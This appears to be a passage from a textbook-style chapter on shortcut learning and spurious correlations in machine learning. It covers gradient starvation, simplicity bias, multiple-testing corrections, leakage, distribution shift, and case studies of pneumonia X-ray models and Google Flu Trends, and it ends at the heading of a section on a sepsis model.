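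Starvation explains why a feature learned second stays behind, but not which feature the network learns first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove which comes first in one artificial task. Each case has d inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, which is called *exclusive or* (XOR). The hospital's X-ray negatives had the same structure. The third input is a shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases. The remaining inputs are noise. The network has one layer of hidden units and trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions.

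Training goes through two phases:

1. While the weights are small, the shortcut and the XOR feature both grow by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The shortcut also gets a fixed boost, which is larger than the XOR feature's by a factor of about √d. The reason is that the shortcut correlates with the label by itself, while the XOR inputs are useful only to a hidden unit that already combines them. By the end of this short phase, the network follows the shortcut on nearly every input.
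2. For most of the training, the errors on the majority are small. The shortcut's growth slows down, but the XOR feature's growth slows far more, because the bound on it shrinks exponentially as the shortcut gets stronger.

The full theorem covers a shortcut that is as strong as possible, meaning that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100 per cent on cases where the shortcut is right and zero on cases where it is wrong. This happens after about as much training as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. So a shortcut can prevent a network from learning a rule from an amount of data that would otherwise have been enough.

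For a shortcut with a constant share of exceptions, such as 10 per cent, the proof of the first phase still holds, but the proof of the second does not. The exceptions keep producing large errors, and these can push the shortcut's weight back down once it has grown too far. LaBonte and Muthukumar then have only simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs, several hidden units picked up the XOR feature around step 500 if exceptions were common enough, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It kept the shortcut in other hidden units, a separation that some retraining methods exploit. In the calculation, which follows a single idealised hidden unit, the XOR feature grows at the rate

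2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

That gives 0.40 if one case in ten is an exception and 0.09 if one in a hundred is. In this simplified model, the network therefore takes more than four times as long to stop relying on the shortcut with the rarer exceptions.

### When more data changes the rule

If exceptions are what moves a network away from a shortcut, the number of examples should matter as well as the share of exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the two together. Imagine that two people have the same patient records, but only one of them has the diagnoses and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the diagnoses and then supply whatever information the rule leaves out. For N patients, the expected total is

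bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves roughly like the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the rule itself and the corrections for its mistakes. The rule's length is fixed, but the corrections get longer with every patient. The total is therefore shortest for a simple, inaccurate rule when the data set is small, and for a complex, accurate rule when it is large.

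Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong for 10 per cent of patients. Encoding each patient's label takes another 0.469 bits, the entropy of a group split 90 to 10. A competing rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but is always right, so the labels need no extra bits. With 100 patients, the shortcut needs only 57 bits in total. With 10,000 patients, it needs 4,700 bits, so the competing rule gives the shorter description. The totals are equal when 10 + 0.469N = 1,000, or at about 2,100 patients. If the shortcut were wrong for only 1 per cent of patients, each label would take 0.081 bits, and the totals would be equal at about 12,000 patients.

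Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or not. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. Across experiments with features of varying reliability and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

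The close match is less surprising given how the researchers measured complexity. Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a rule directly, so they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra loss before the network had learned that feature. A "simple" feature is thus one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory predicts what a network does with several features from how it learns each one separately. A developer can't use it to determine from the images alone which feature is simple.

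This account helps explain Shah and colleagues' odd result, in which networks kept relying on a simple, noisy feature although they had enough examples to learn a complex, perfect one. On this account, a network may need more data to learn a complex feature instead of a simple one than to learn the complex feature on its own, so a much larger sample might have changed the outcome.

More data does not always help, though. If the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, a more complex rule can never gain an advantage by fitting the data better. Adding a million more patients from the year when marker and opacity always agreed would leave the network just as likely to learn the marker.

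More data doesn't help either if the shortcut is the better predictor. In the hospital's original records, the marker is wrong for 10 per cent of patients, which comes to 0.469 bits per patient, and the opacity is wrong for 20 per cent, which comes to 0.722 bits. A rule based only on the opacity would therefore need more bits than one based only on the marker, for any number of patients. With enough data, a network might use both features, which reduces the figure to 0.364 bits per patient, but dropping the marker would not save any bits.

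More data can even move a network away from a rule that would hold elsewhere. Marty and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the labels in a set of images, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. The images came from two equally common sources with opposite colour codes, so colour alone could not predict the label. Each image also had a pattern along one edge, drawn from 50 that belonged to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify each image's source and then use its colour to get every label right. With a moderate number of examples, networks relied mostly on shape, but with more they switched to the patterns, which would not help with images from a new source.

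Marty and colleagues point out that training on less data would protect the network in such a case. But a hospital would usually do better to collect different data. Adding scans from places that use portable scanners for every patient would make the marker wrong more often, so the network would need less data to learn a rule based on the lungs.

### Changing the training method

Developers can also try to change which features a network learns from the same data. Most classifiers are *discriminative*: they learn the probability of each label given the input. A *generative classifier*, such as Naive Bayes, learns the probability of each input given the label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers should prevent starvation. A discriminative network has little left to learn once it can predict pneumonia from the marker, but a generative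 one still has to model the rest of the X-ray, including the lungs.

They built generative classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they trained a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a code for the label. To classify a comment, they chose the code that made it most probable.

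They compared these models with ordinary ERM and with three methods designed to counter shortcuts, on five standard benchmarks. Waterbirds has the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the men in the data are blond. Camelyon has tissue images and tests on a new hospital, FMoW has satellite images, and CivilComments has online comments. In the table below, the *shifted test* is the new hospital for Camelyon and, for the others, worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. (FMoW's test images also come from a later period.)

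| Benchmark | Familiar data, ERM | Familiar data, generative | Shifted test, ERM | Shifted test, best of the three methods | Shifted test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

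The generative classifiers did best on every shifted test, but by very different margins. On CelebA, they beat the next-best method by half a point. On CivilComments, they scored eight points higher than ERM on the worst group but almost eleven points lower on familiar data.

Li and colleagues also checked other explanations for the gains. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary image network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better. For text, they compared models of the same design and size. Learning to model the text given the label raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7 to 61.4 per cent, while combining ordinary classification with learning to model the text without the label left it at 35.4. The image models got some help from a component already trained on other images. Replacing it with a simple encoding reduced the Waterbirds figure from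 79.4 to 61.7 per cent, still far above ERM, and improved the Camelyon figure.

The method takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process each image a hundred times or more for every possible label. It also isn't always better. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with a simple generative method on artificial data in which a shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time. When the intended feature varied little within each label, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after just 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when the intended feature varied a lot, the generative method did worse on both familiar cases and exceptions.

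In the hospital example, too, naive Bayes weighted the marker as heavily as logistic regression did. Generative training makes a model learn about the lungs, but the model can still give more weight to the marker if it predicts better than the lungs do.

An easier change is to increase the *learning rate*, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on the same data at different rates, in most experiments until they classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data in which the shortcut did not help predict the label. Higher rates gave better accuracy, up to the point where training broke down. The choice of rate changed accuracy by up to about 50 per cent. On coloured digits,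 where colour was misleading in 2.5 per cent of the training images, accuracy at the best and worst rates differed by about 4 per cent for a simple network, 23 per cent for ResNet18 and 31 per cent for the larger ResNet50.

Their explanation starts from the same remaining errors as gradient starvation. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so a network that follows the shortcut soon becomes overconfident, and its loss on the exceptions becomes very large. Suppose that training on the hospital's original records has raised the marker's weight until the network gives the label suggested by the marker a probability of 0.99. The error is 0.01 for the 90 per cent of patients whose marker is right and 0.99 for the other 10 per cent. That 10 per cent now pushes the opacity's weight eleven times as hard as all the other patients together (0.059 against 0.005). It also pushes the marker's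 weight down. At the marker's best-fitting weight of 2.197, the two groups would contribute equally.

In logistic regression, this changes only the path training takes, because the final weights are the same. A neural network can end up with many different rules, so the path may determine which one it learns. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks did better on the unbiased test if exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of their training loss. That correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and they describe their account as far from complete.

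The explanation also implies that a large learning rate has an effect only when the training data contain exceptions, so it would do nothing in the year when marker and opacity always agreed. Even with exceptions, it may fail. Shah and colleagues varied the learning rate and three other training settings to try to stop networks from relying on the noisy linear feature, but the best networks they found still used only that feature.

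## Checking that a pattern is not a coincidence

All the training methods described so far look for rules that fit the recorded cases well. In any finite sample, some features fit the label by chance, and the more features a program compares, the more closely at least one of them will fit by chance.

### Why a long search finds false rules

A *significance test* calculates a *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the feature and the label were unrelated. By convention, researchers accept a pattern if its p-value is at most 0.05, so an unrelated feature passes about one time in twenty.

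Suppose the hospital tests 10,000 facts about its patients, from their month of birth to the last digit of their phone number, and none of them has any real association with pneumonia. About 500 will still pass a test at the 5 per cent significance level. With n independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for 14 tests and 99.4 per cent for 100.

In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2014) simulated how the largest chance correlation grows with the number of variables. They generated 60 cases with either 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables and recorded the largest correlation, positive or negative, between the first variable and any other. Over 1,000 simulations, this maximum tended to be higher with 6,400 variables. The standard formula for unrelated normal variables gives a typical maximum of about 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48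 with 6,400, whereas a single pair exceeds 0.25 only about one time in twenty.

Combining variables makes the problem worse. With 6,400 variables, Fan and colleagues could pick four whose weighted sum was practically indistinguishable from the first variable. If the first variable were the activity of a gene responsible for a disease, a researcher with 60 patients could not tell it apart from a combination of four irrelevant genes. More patients would help. With 6,000 instead of 60, the largest correlation between the first variable and any other would typically be only about 0.05.

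### Patterns that size alone guarantees

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), Calude and Longo argue that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations. They were responding to a 2008 *Wired* essay by the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, who claimed that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and science could do without theories.

Ramsey theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some kind of order is unavoidable. Suppose a hospital records each day whether it admitted an odd or an even number of patients, writing 1 or 0. Any nine consecutive days include three equally spaced days with the same digit. Eight days can avoid this, as 01100110 does, but a ninth digit completes a triple with days 1 and 5 if it is 0, or with days 3 and 6 if it is 1. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to longer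 patterns and to records with more than two different digits, provided the record is long enough. Since the theorem applies to every such record, even one made by tossing coins, a pattern of this kind is not evidence of an underlying law.

Calude and Longo then count the records that have a description shorter than themselves, and find very few. Among strings of 2,048 binary digits, fewer than one in 10⁸² can be shortened by 13.6 per cent by any program. Most strings are therefore random in this sense, yet the long ones still contain Ramsey's patterns. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and conclude that most correlations are spurious.

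This proves that finding some regularity in a large enough database is not, by itself, a reason to expect the regularity to continue, but it doesn't prove that any particular correlation in real data is a coincidence. The count gives every possible string equal weight, and real hospital records are not random strings. In the invented hospital, knowing the marker saves about 530 of the 1,000 bits needed to list the diagnoses. The probability that a random list would allow such a saving is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

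The argument also treats all growth in data alike. Adding variables creates more opportunities for coincidence, but adding cases makes the false rules on a fixed list less likely to fit the data by chance. Calude and Longo object to letting data mining replace the scientific method, not to data mining itself, and their proof does not rule out testing a pattern on new cases.

### Correcting for the search

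To test for coincidence, the hospital should decide on the set of candidate rules before looking at the results. The set has to include every rule the program could have returned, not just those that looked promising. *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) illustrates this with 10,000 random records in which every rule was false. Twelve rules had a support above 2,600 records. Correcting for only those twelve would lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.00417, and two of them would still pass, with p-values of 0.00112. They were among the twelve because chance had inflated their support.

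The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. For 10,000 candidates, 0.05 becomes 0.000005. The chance of accepting any false rule cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 10,000 × 0.000005 = 0.05, even if the rules are related to one another. *Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10,000, the next with 0.05/9,999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

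A hospital that can tolerate a few false rules can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false rules among those it accepts. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The hospital sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/10,000, and accepts the first k rules.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 candidates are real and that each of these has a p-value of 0.0001. The methods then give very different results:

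| Method | Largest p-value accepted | Real rules accepted | False rules expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 100 | 495 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 0 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | about 0.0005 | 100 | about 5 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not cover every way rules can be related. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version does, but it would divide the threshold here by a further 9.8 and reject all 100 real rules.

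The other option is to search for rules in one half of the data, then test the surviving rules on the other half. The correction then only needs to account for the rules tested, however many the search considered. This is usually the only practical option for a neural network, because nobody can list the rules that training might have produced. The finished network counts as a single rule when tested on the held-out cases.

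Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, tested a Bonferroni correction and held-out data as ways to screen out false association rules. He generated 100 data sets, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes-or-no features, and used a program to find the 1,000 strongest rules with up to four features on the left-hand side. Without a correction, the program returned 1,000 false rules every time, even when each rule had to pass a test at the 0.05 level. Some had a confidence as high as 0.618, although the true figure was 0.5. With a Bonferroni correction for all 12.3 billion possible rules, no rules passed in any data set. None passed when they were tested on a held-out half of the data either.

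Real data also produced many doubtful rules. In records of 5,822 insurance customers, an uncorrected search found more than 100,000 rules, while no corrected method accepted more than 78. That ratio depends heavily on how the program searched. It considered only rules that applied to at least 5,612 of the customers. When Webb instead ranked rules by strength of association, more than 155,000 passed a Bonferroni correction before he stopped the program.

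A rule can also pass when only part of it helps predict the outcome. "Marker and born on a Tuesday ⇒ pneumonia" has a confidence of about 0.9, well above the overall rate of pneumonia, but the day of birth contributes nothing. In a sample, its confidence will exceed that of "marker ⇒ pneumonia" about half the time by chance. Webb therefore also tests each rule against the versions of it that leave out one feature.

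### What the corrections miss

Stricter tests also reject real rules, and the Bonferroni correction rejects more of them as the search widens. In Webb's 2006 experiments on clicks at an online shop, 941 rules passed the correction when a rule's left side could have up to two items. Allowing up to five items raised the number of possible rules from 61 million to 123 trillion, and the number that passed fell to 594. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) recovers some of the lost rules by setting different thresholds for different parts of the search, while still strictly controlling false ones.

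Splitting the data also loses rules, in this case because each half contains less evidence. Across ten real data sets, Bonferroni made 16,238 discoveries, counting a rule once for each search setting that turned it up. The split missed 2,554 of these. In 2,021 cases, the program never found the rule in the first half, mostly because its support there was too low, and in the other 533 the rule failed the test on the second half. But the split also made 7,227 discoveries that Bonferroni missed, about two thirds of them in the online shop's data. These totals depend on the minimum support Webb chose, but splitting tended to do better in large searches and Bonferroni in small ones.

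### How precise a held-out score is

Besides deciding whether a pattern is real, the hospital needs to know how accurate its rule is. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the accuracy on n held-out cases, Â, is likely to be from the accuracy A in the population they came from:

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. With 1,000 cases and one rule fixed in advance,

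ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000) = √(3.689/2,000) = 0.043

The true accuracy is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the score. If the hospital instead scores 10,000 rules on those same cases and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all of them at once. As with Bonferroni, each rule gets a 10,000th of the permitted risk:

ε = √(ln(2 × 10,000/0.05) / 2,000) = √(12.899/2,000) = 0.080

With 10,000 rules, the margin grows to 8.0 points. It less than doubles because it depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. This margin is also somewhat cautious, since if all 10,000 rules guessed by tossing a coin, the best would typically score about 56 per cent on the 1,000 cases, six points above its true accuracy of 50 per cent.

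The hospital could instead choose a rule using 500 of the cases and test it on the other 500. The margin would then be 6.1 points, but the hospital would be more likely to pick a worse rule because it would have fewer cases to base the choice on.

### Reusing a test set

The 8.0-point margin applies only if all 10,000 rules were fixed before anyone scored them on the test cases. But developers often test a model, change it in response to the score and test it again. The test cases then influence the model even though it never trains on them.

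A rule built using earlier scores on a set of cases can score well on those cases by chance. Suppose 100 rules each toss a coin for every patient and are scored on the same 1,000 cases. If the answers of every rule that scores below 50 per cent are then reversed, the rules average about 51.3 per cent on those cases. A majority vote of all 100 gets about 60 per cent on them, but would be right only half the time on new patients. If all 101 rules, including the vote, had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin would be 6.4 points. The vote's score is about ten points too high because the vote was built from the earlier scores.

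Machine-learning competitions can reveal the problem, because many rank entrants publicly on one test set during the contest. A Google blog describes the symptom as a public score that keeps improving while the model's true performance does not. Testing on fresh cases from the same source reveals the gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for it in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where a second test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so reusing a test set seems to do much less damage than the coin-tossing example might suggest, at least in competitions of this kind.

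When the risk matters, a developer can save a final test set and use it only once. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes an alternative that Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and others. Developers can use the training data freely but consult the held-out cases only through an algorithm that limits how much it reveals about them.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when training uses information from the test cases, or information that won't be available when the prediction is needed. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor, 2022) says it has long been recognised as a leading cause of errors in machine learning applications.

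Leakage could happen at the hospital in several ways. If one patient's scans end up in both the training and the test data, a network can match the patient's ribs to the diagnosis it was trained on. If the records include antibiotics prescribed after the diagnosis, a model can use the prescription to "predict" pneumonia. A less obvious mistake is to choose features before dividing the data. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 features that are unrelated to pneumonia. It uses all 1,000 patients to pick the 20 features that happen to correlate most with pneumonia, and only then sets half the patients aside for testing. A majority vote of the 20 will score about 68 per cent on the held-out half, but 50 per cent on new patients.

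An implausibly high score is the usual warning sign, and the hospital can investigate it by shuffling the diagnoses among patients and repeating the whole procedure. Shuffling removes any real association, so a sound procedure should score about 50 per cent, while one that chooses features too early would still score about 68 per cent. Shuffling also reveals the effect of repeated patients, provided that all scans of the same person receive the same shuffled diagnosis. It doesn't reveal leakage from the antibiotics, because it breaks their link with the diagnosis too. To find that kind of leakage, the hospital has to check when each feature was recorded.

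### Shortcuts pass the test

The scanner marker passes all these checks. If it were unrelated to pneumonia, the chance of finding it on the scans of at least 450 of the 500 patients with the disease would be less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so the correlation would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for trillions of candidates. The marker is also not a case of leakage, because it is on the scan before anyone makes a diagnosis.

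On 1,000 new patients from the same hospital, the rule "marker ⇒ pneumonia" would again be right about 90 per cent of the time. Even if it were the best of 10,000 rules chosen using those cases, its true accuracy would be at least 82 per cent by Hoeffding's margin. But that figure applies only to this hospital, not to one that uses portable scanners for everybody. Held-out cases from the first hospital contain the same shortcut as the training data, so passing the test only rules out coincidence, at the chosen level of confidence.

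## Judging whether a rule will hold in a new setting

A held-out test measures how well a model does at the hospital that supplied its training data. Knowing why each feature occurs with the label helps in judging how the model will do elsewhere, because the reason determines which changes would stop them from occurring together.

### Where a correlation comes from

Coincidence aside, a feature and a label can correlate because one causes the other, because a confounder causes both, or because of how cases entered the data.

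| Origin | Example | Change that breaks the rule | Change that leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the label | Drought predicts a poor harvest | Farmers start to irrigate | Droughts become more frequent |
| The label causes the feature | Fever predicts pneumonia | Patients take fever-reducing drugs before they arrive | Pneumonia becomes more common, though a fever then signals a higher risk |
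| A confounder causes both | In a group of mixed ages, taller people have higher raw IQ scores | Researchers test only ten-year-olds | Researchers test another town with the same mix of ages |
| Selection | Inpatients without one disease are likelier to have another | The hospital starts admitting people for other reasons | Either disease becomes more common |

The way data are selected can produce a perfect rule linking two unrelated things. Suppose two diseases each affect 10 per cent of a town, independently of each other, and the hospital admits everyone with at least one of them and nobody else. Every inpatient without the first disease has the second, so a rule that infers the second disease from the absence of the first is always right in the hospital. In the town as a whole, it is right for only 10 per cent of the people without the first disease.

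The direction of the cause is not enough to tell whether a rule will hold, though. At the invented hospital, pneumonia causes both the opacity and the marker. It causes the opacity by filling parts of the lung with fluid, which will happen in much the same way at any hospital. But it leads to the marker partly through a staff decision about which scanner to use, which a new manager could change.

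Some features depend on medical practices that nearly all hospitals share. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might then do well at many hospitals but miss patients in the emergency department, who have no tube because they haven't been diagnosed yet. A new setting can therefore be an earlier stage of the same patients' care.

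### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model meets in use. Write x for the features, y for the label, and p₁ and p₂ for the distributions at the first and second hospital. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

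In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but the risk for each kind of case does not:

p₁(x) ≠ p₂(x), p₁(y | x) = p₂(y | x)

The second hospital might have older patients, with the same risk of pneumonia at each age. A model that gives the correct risk for every age remains correct there, but one that is only roughly right for the ages most common in its training data may be wrong for older patients. Similarly, a straight line fitted to cool-day customer numbers on the Montréal café terraces describes those days quite well, but on a hot day it predicts more customers than the terraces can seat.

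In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs:

p₁(y) ≠ p₂(y), p₁(x | y) = p₂(x | y)

Suppose only 5 per cent of the second hospital's patients have pneumonia, instead of 50 per cent. Opacities still appear on 80 per cent of scans with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 40 of the 50 with pneumonia have an opacity, and so do 190 of the 950 without it. A patient with an opacity therefore has a 17 per cent chance of having pneumonia, compared with 80 per cent at the first hospital. The developer can correct the model's predictions without retraining it, by multiplying the odds it gives each patient by the overall odds of pneumonia at the second hospital (1/19) divided by those at the first (1). Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the rule "opacity ⇒ pneumonia" is still right for 80 per cent of patients.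 Predicting "no pneumonia" for everybody would now be right for 95 per cent.

In *concept shift*, the same features come to indicate a different risk:

p₁(y | x) ≠ p₂(y | x)

Label shift also changes this probability, as in the fall from 80 to 17 per cent. The term is most useful for changes that remain after correcting for how common the label is, when p(x | y) has changed as well. The marker is an example if the second hospital uses portable scanners for everybody. Papers use different names for these shifts. Barsbey and colleagues, for instance, call a change in p(y) *subpopulation shift* and a change in p(x | y) *mechanism shift*.

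### When people respond to the rule

Using a rule can also cause a shift that makes it less accurate. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts blocking the old wording. At the invented hospital, suppose doctors read scans sooner if the model predicts pneumonia, and staff notice that portable scans get read first. They then use the portable scanner for 200 more patients whose scans they want read quickly, none of whom has pneumonia. The marker now appears on 250 of the 500 scans without pneumonia instead of 50, and the accuracy of "marker ⇒ pneumonia" falls from 90 to 70 per cent.

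A successful rule can also distort the data collected while it is in use. If a high score leads doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents serious illness, the data will show a high score followed by no serious illness. A developer who retrains on such data may get a model that gives low scores to patients with the same warning signs.

### The second hospital in numbers

Suppose now that the second hospital differs from the first only in how it uses the marker. The share of patients with pneumonia is the same, and opacities are just as informative. The logistic regression fitted at the first hospital follows the marker whenever the marker and opacity disagree, so its accuracy is the share of patients for whom the marker is correct.

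The table below also gives the model's *AUC* (area under the curve), the usual measure in medical studies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Marker at the second hospital | Accuracy of the fitted model | AUC of the fitted model | Accuracy of opacity alone |
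|---|---|---|---|
| As at the first hospital | 90% | 0.95 | 80% |
| On every scan | 50% | 0.80 | 80% |
| On a random half of scans | 50% | 0.65 | 80% |
| Reversed (10% of scans with pneumonia, 90% of the others) | 10% | 0.15 | 80% |

If every scan has the marker, the model predicts pneumonia for all 1,000 patients. It still gives patients with an opacity a higher risk than the others, 97 per cent compared with 69 per cent, so raising the threshold from 50 to 80 per cent would restore an accuracy of 80 per cent. If the marker appears at random, it also disrupts the ranking, and no threshold gets more than 65 per cent of patients right.

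More data from the first hospital would not help. Increasing the held-out test from 1,000 cases to 100,000 shrinks Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 percentage points to 0.4, but the test still measures only the accuracy at the first hospital, which is 90 per cent. A better algorithm could not solve the problem from those records alone either, because they would be the same whether the second hospital used the marker in the same way, at random or in reverse.

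Fokoué (2026) states the general point as part of a theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. With enough data from one setting, ERM converges on the rule with the lowest error in that setting, but a different rule may have a lower error in its worst setting. He also claims that any rule using non-causal features must fail in some setting, but his proof assumes that a feature with a constant relation to the label must be a cause, and fever may be a counterexample.

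Adding patients from the second hospital, however, would change the rule. If the marker is random there, adding about 334 of them to the original 1,000 lowers the marker's accuracy in the pooled data to just below 80 per cent, so a model fitted to the pool follows the opacity instead. That model would be right 80 per cent of the time at both hospitals, which is ten points lower than before at the first. This calculation assumes that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. If it is not, the model can use the hospital a patient came from as a new shortcut.

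### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured the AUC on patients whose images had not been used in training.

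| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other's hospital. Their results in Indiana were not clearly different from those at their own hospitals, but the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate decline.

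The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled test often compares a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not, and a network can rank that pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pooled score was therefore misleading, and the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana exaggerates how much worse the network did at a new hospital, since 0.815 is no worse than its AUC within either training hospital.

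To test whether differences in prevalence were responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, always with 5 per cent pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had 5 per cent, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai (9.9 per cent against 0.1 per cent), the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The effect was similar when nearly all the cases were at NIH instead, with AUCs of 0.849 and 0.683. Because the researchers set the prevalence themselves, this experiment is much stronger evidence than the comparison of existing data sets.

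Even with the metal token removed, other parts of the image would have revealed the hospital. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average.

Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable ward scans from its portable emergency department scans without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted.

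The hospitals also differed in what counted as pneumonia. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. The patients, the images and the meaning of the label therefore all changed between these hospitals.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. According to the review *Social media*, its engineers compared 50 million common search queries with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. They built a linear model from the 45 queries that matched best, and it reportedly agreed with the CDC data with 97 per cent accuracy.

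Flu makes people search for its symptoms, so the rule used an effect to predict its cause. But people also search for other reasons. The review attributes later overestimates to news coverage, which prompted searches about flu, and to illnesses with similar symptoms, which are hard to distinguish from flu. Because the searches were chosen from 50 million candidates, some may also have matched the flu data only by coincidence.

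Google updated the model in September 2009 to include data from the start of that year's flu pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). Its estimates were still too high between 2011 and 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) cites a February 2013 report that the system was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC estimated. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

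Lazer and colleagues attribute the errors in Google's estimates to "big data hubris", the assumption that large data sets can replace traditional data collection, and "algorithm dynamics", changes in the search service and in how people use it. They found that continual recalibration could have made the estimates much better, but say it is no substitute for ongoing evaluation. The estimates could be checked for error only because the CDC kept collecting its own figures instead of relying on Google's.

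### A sepsis model in use

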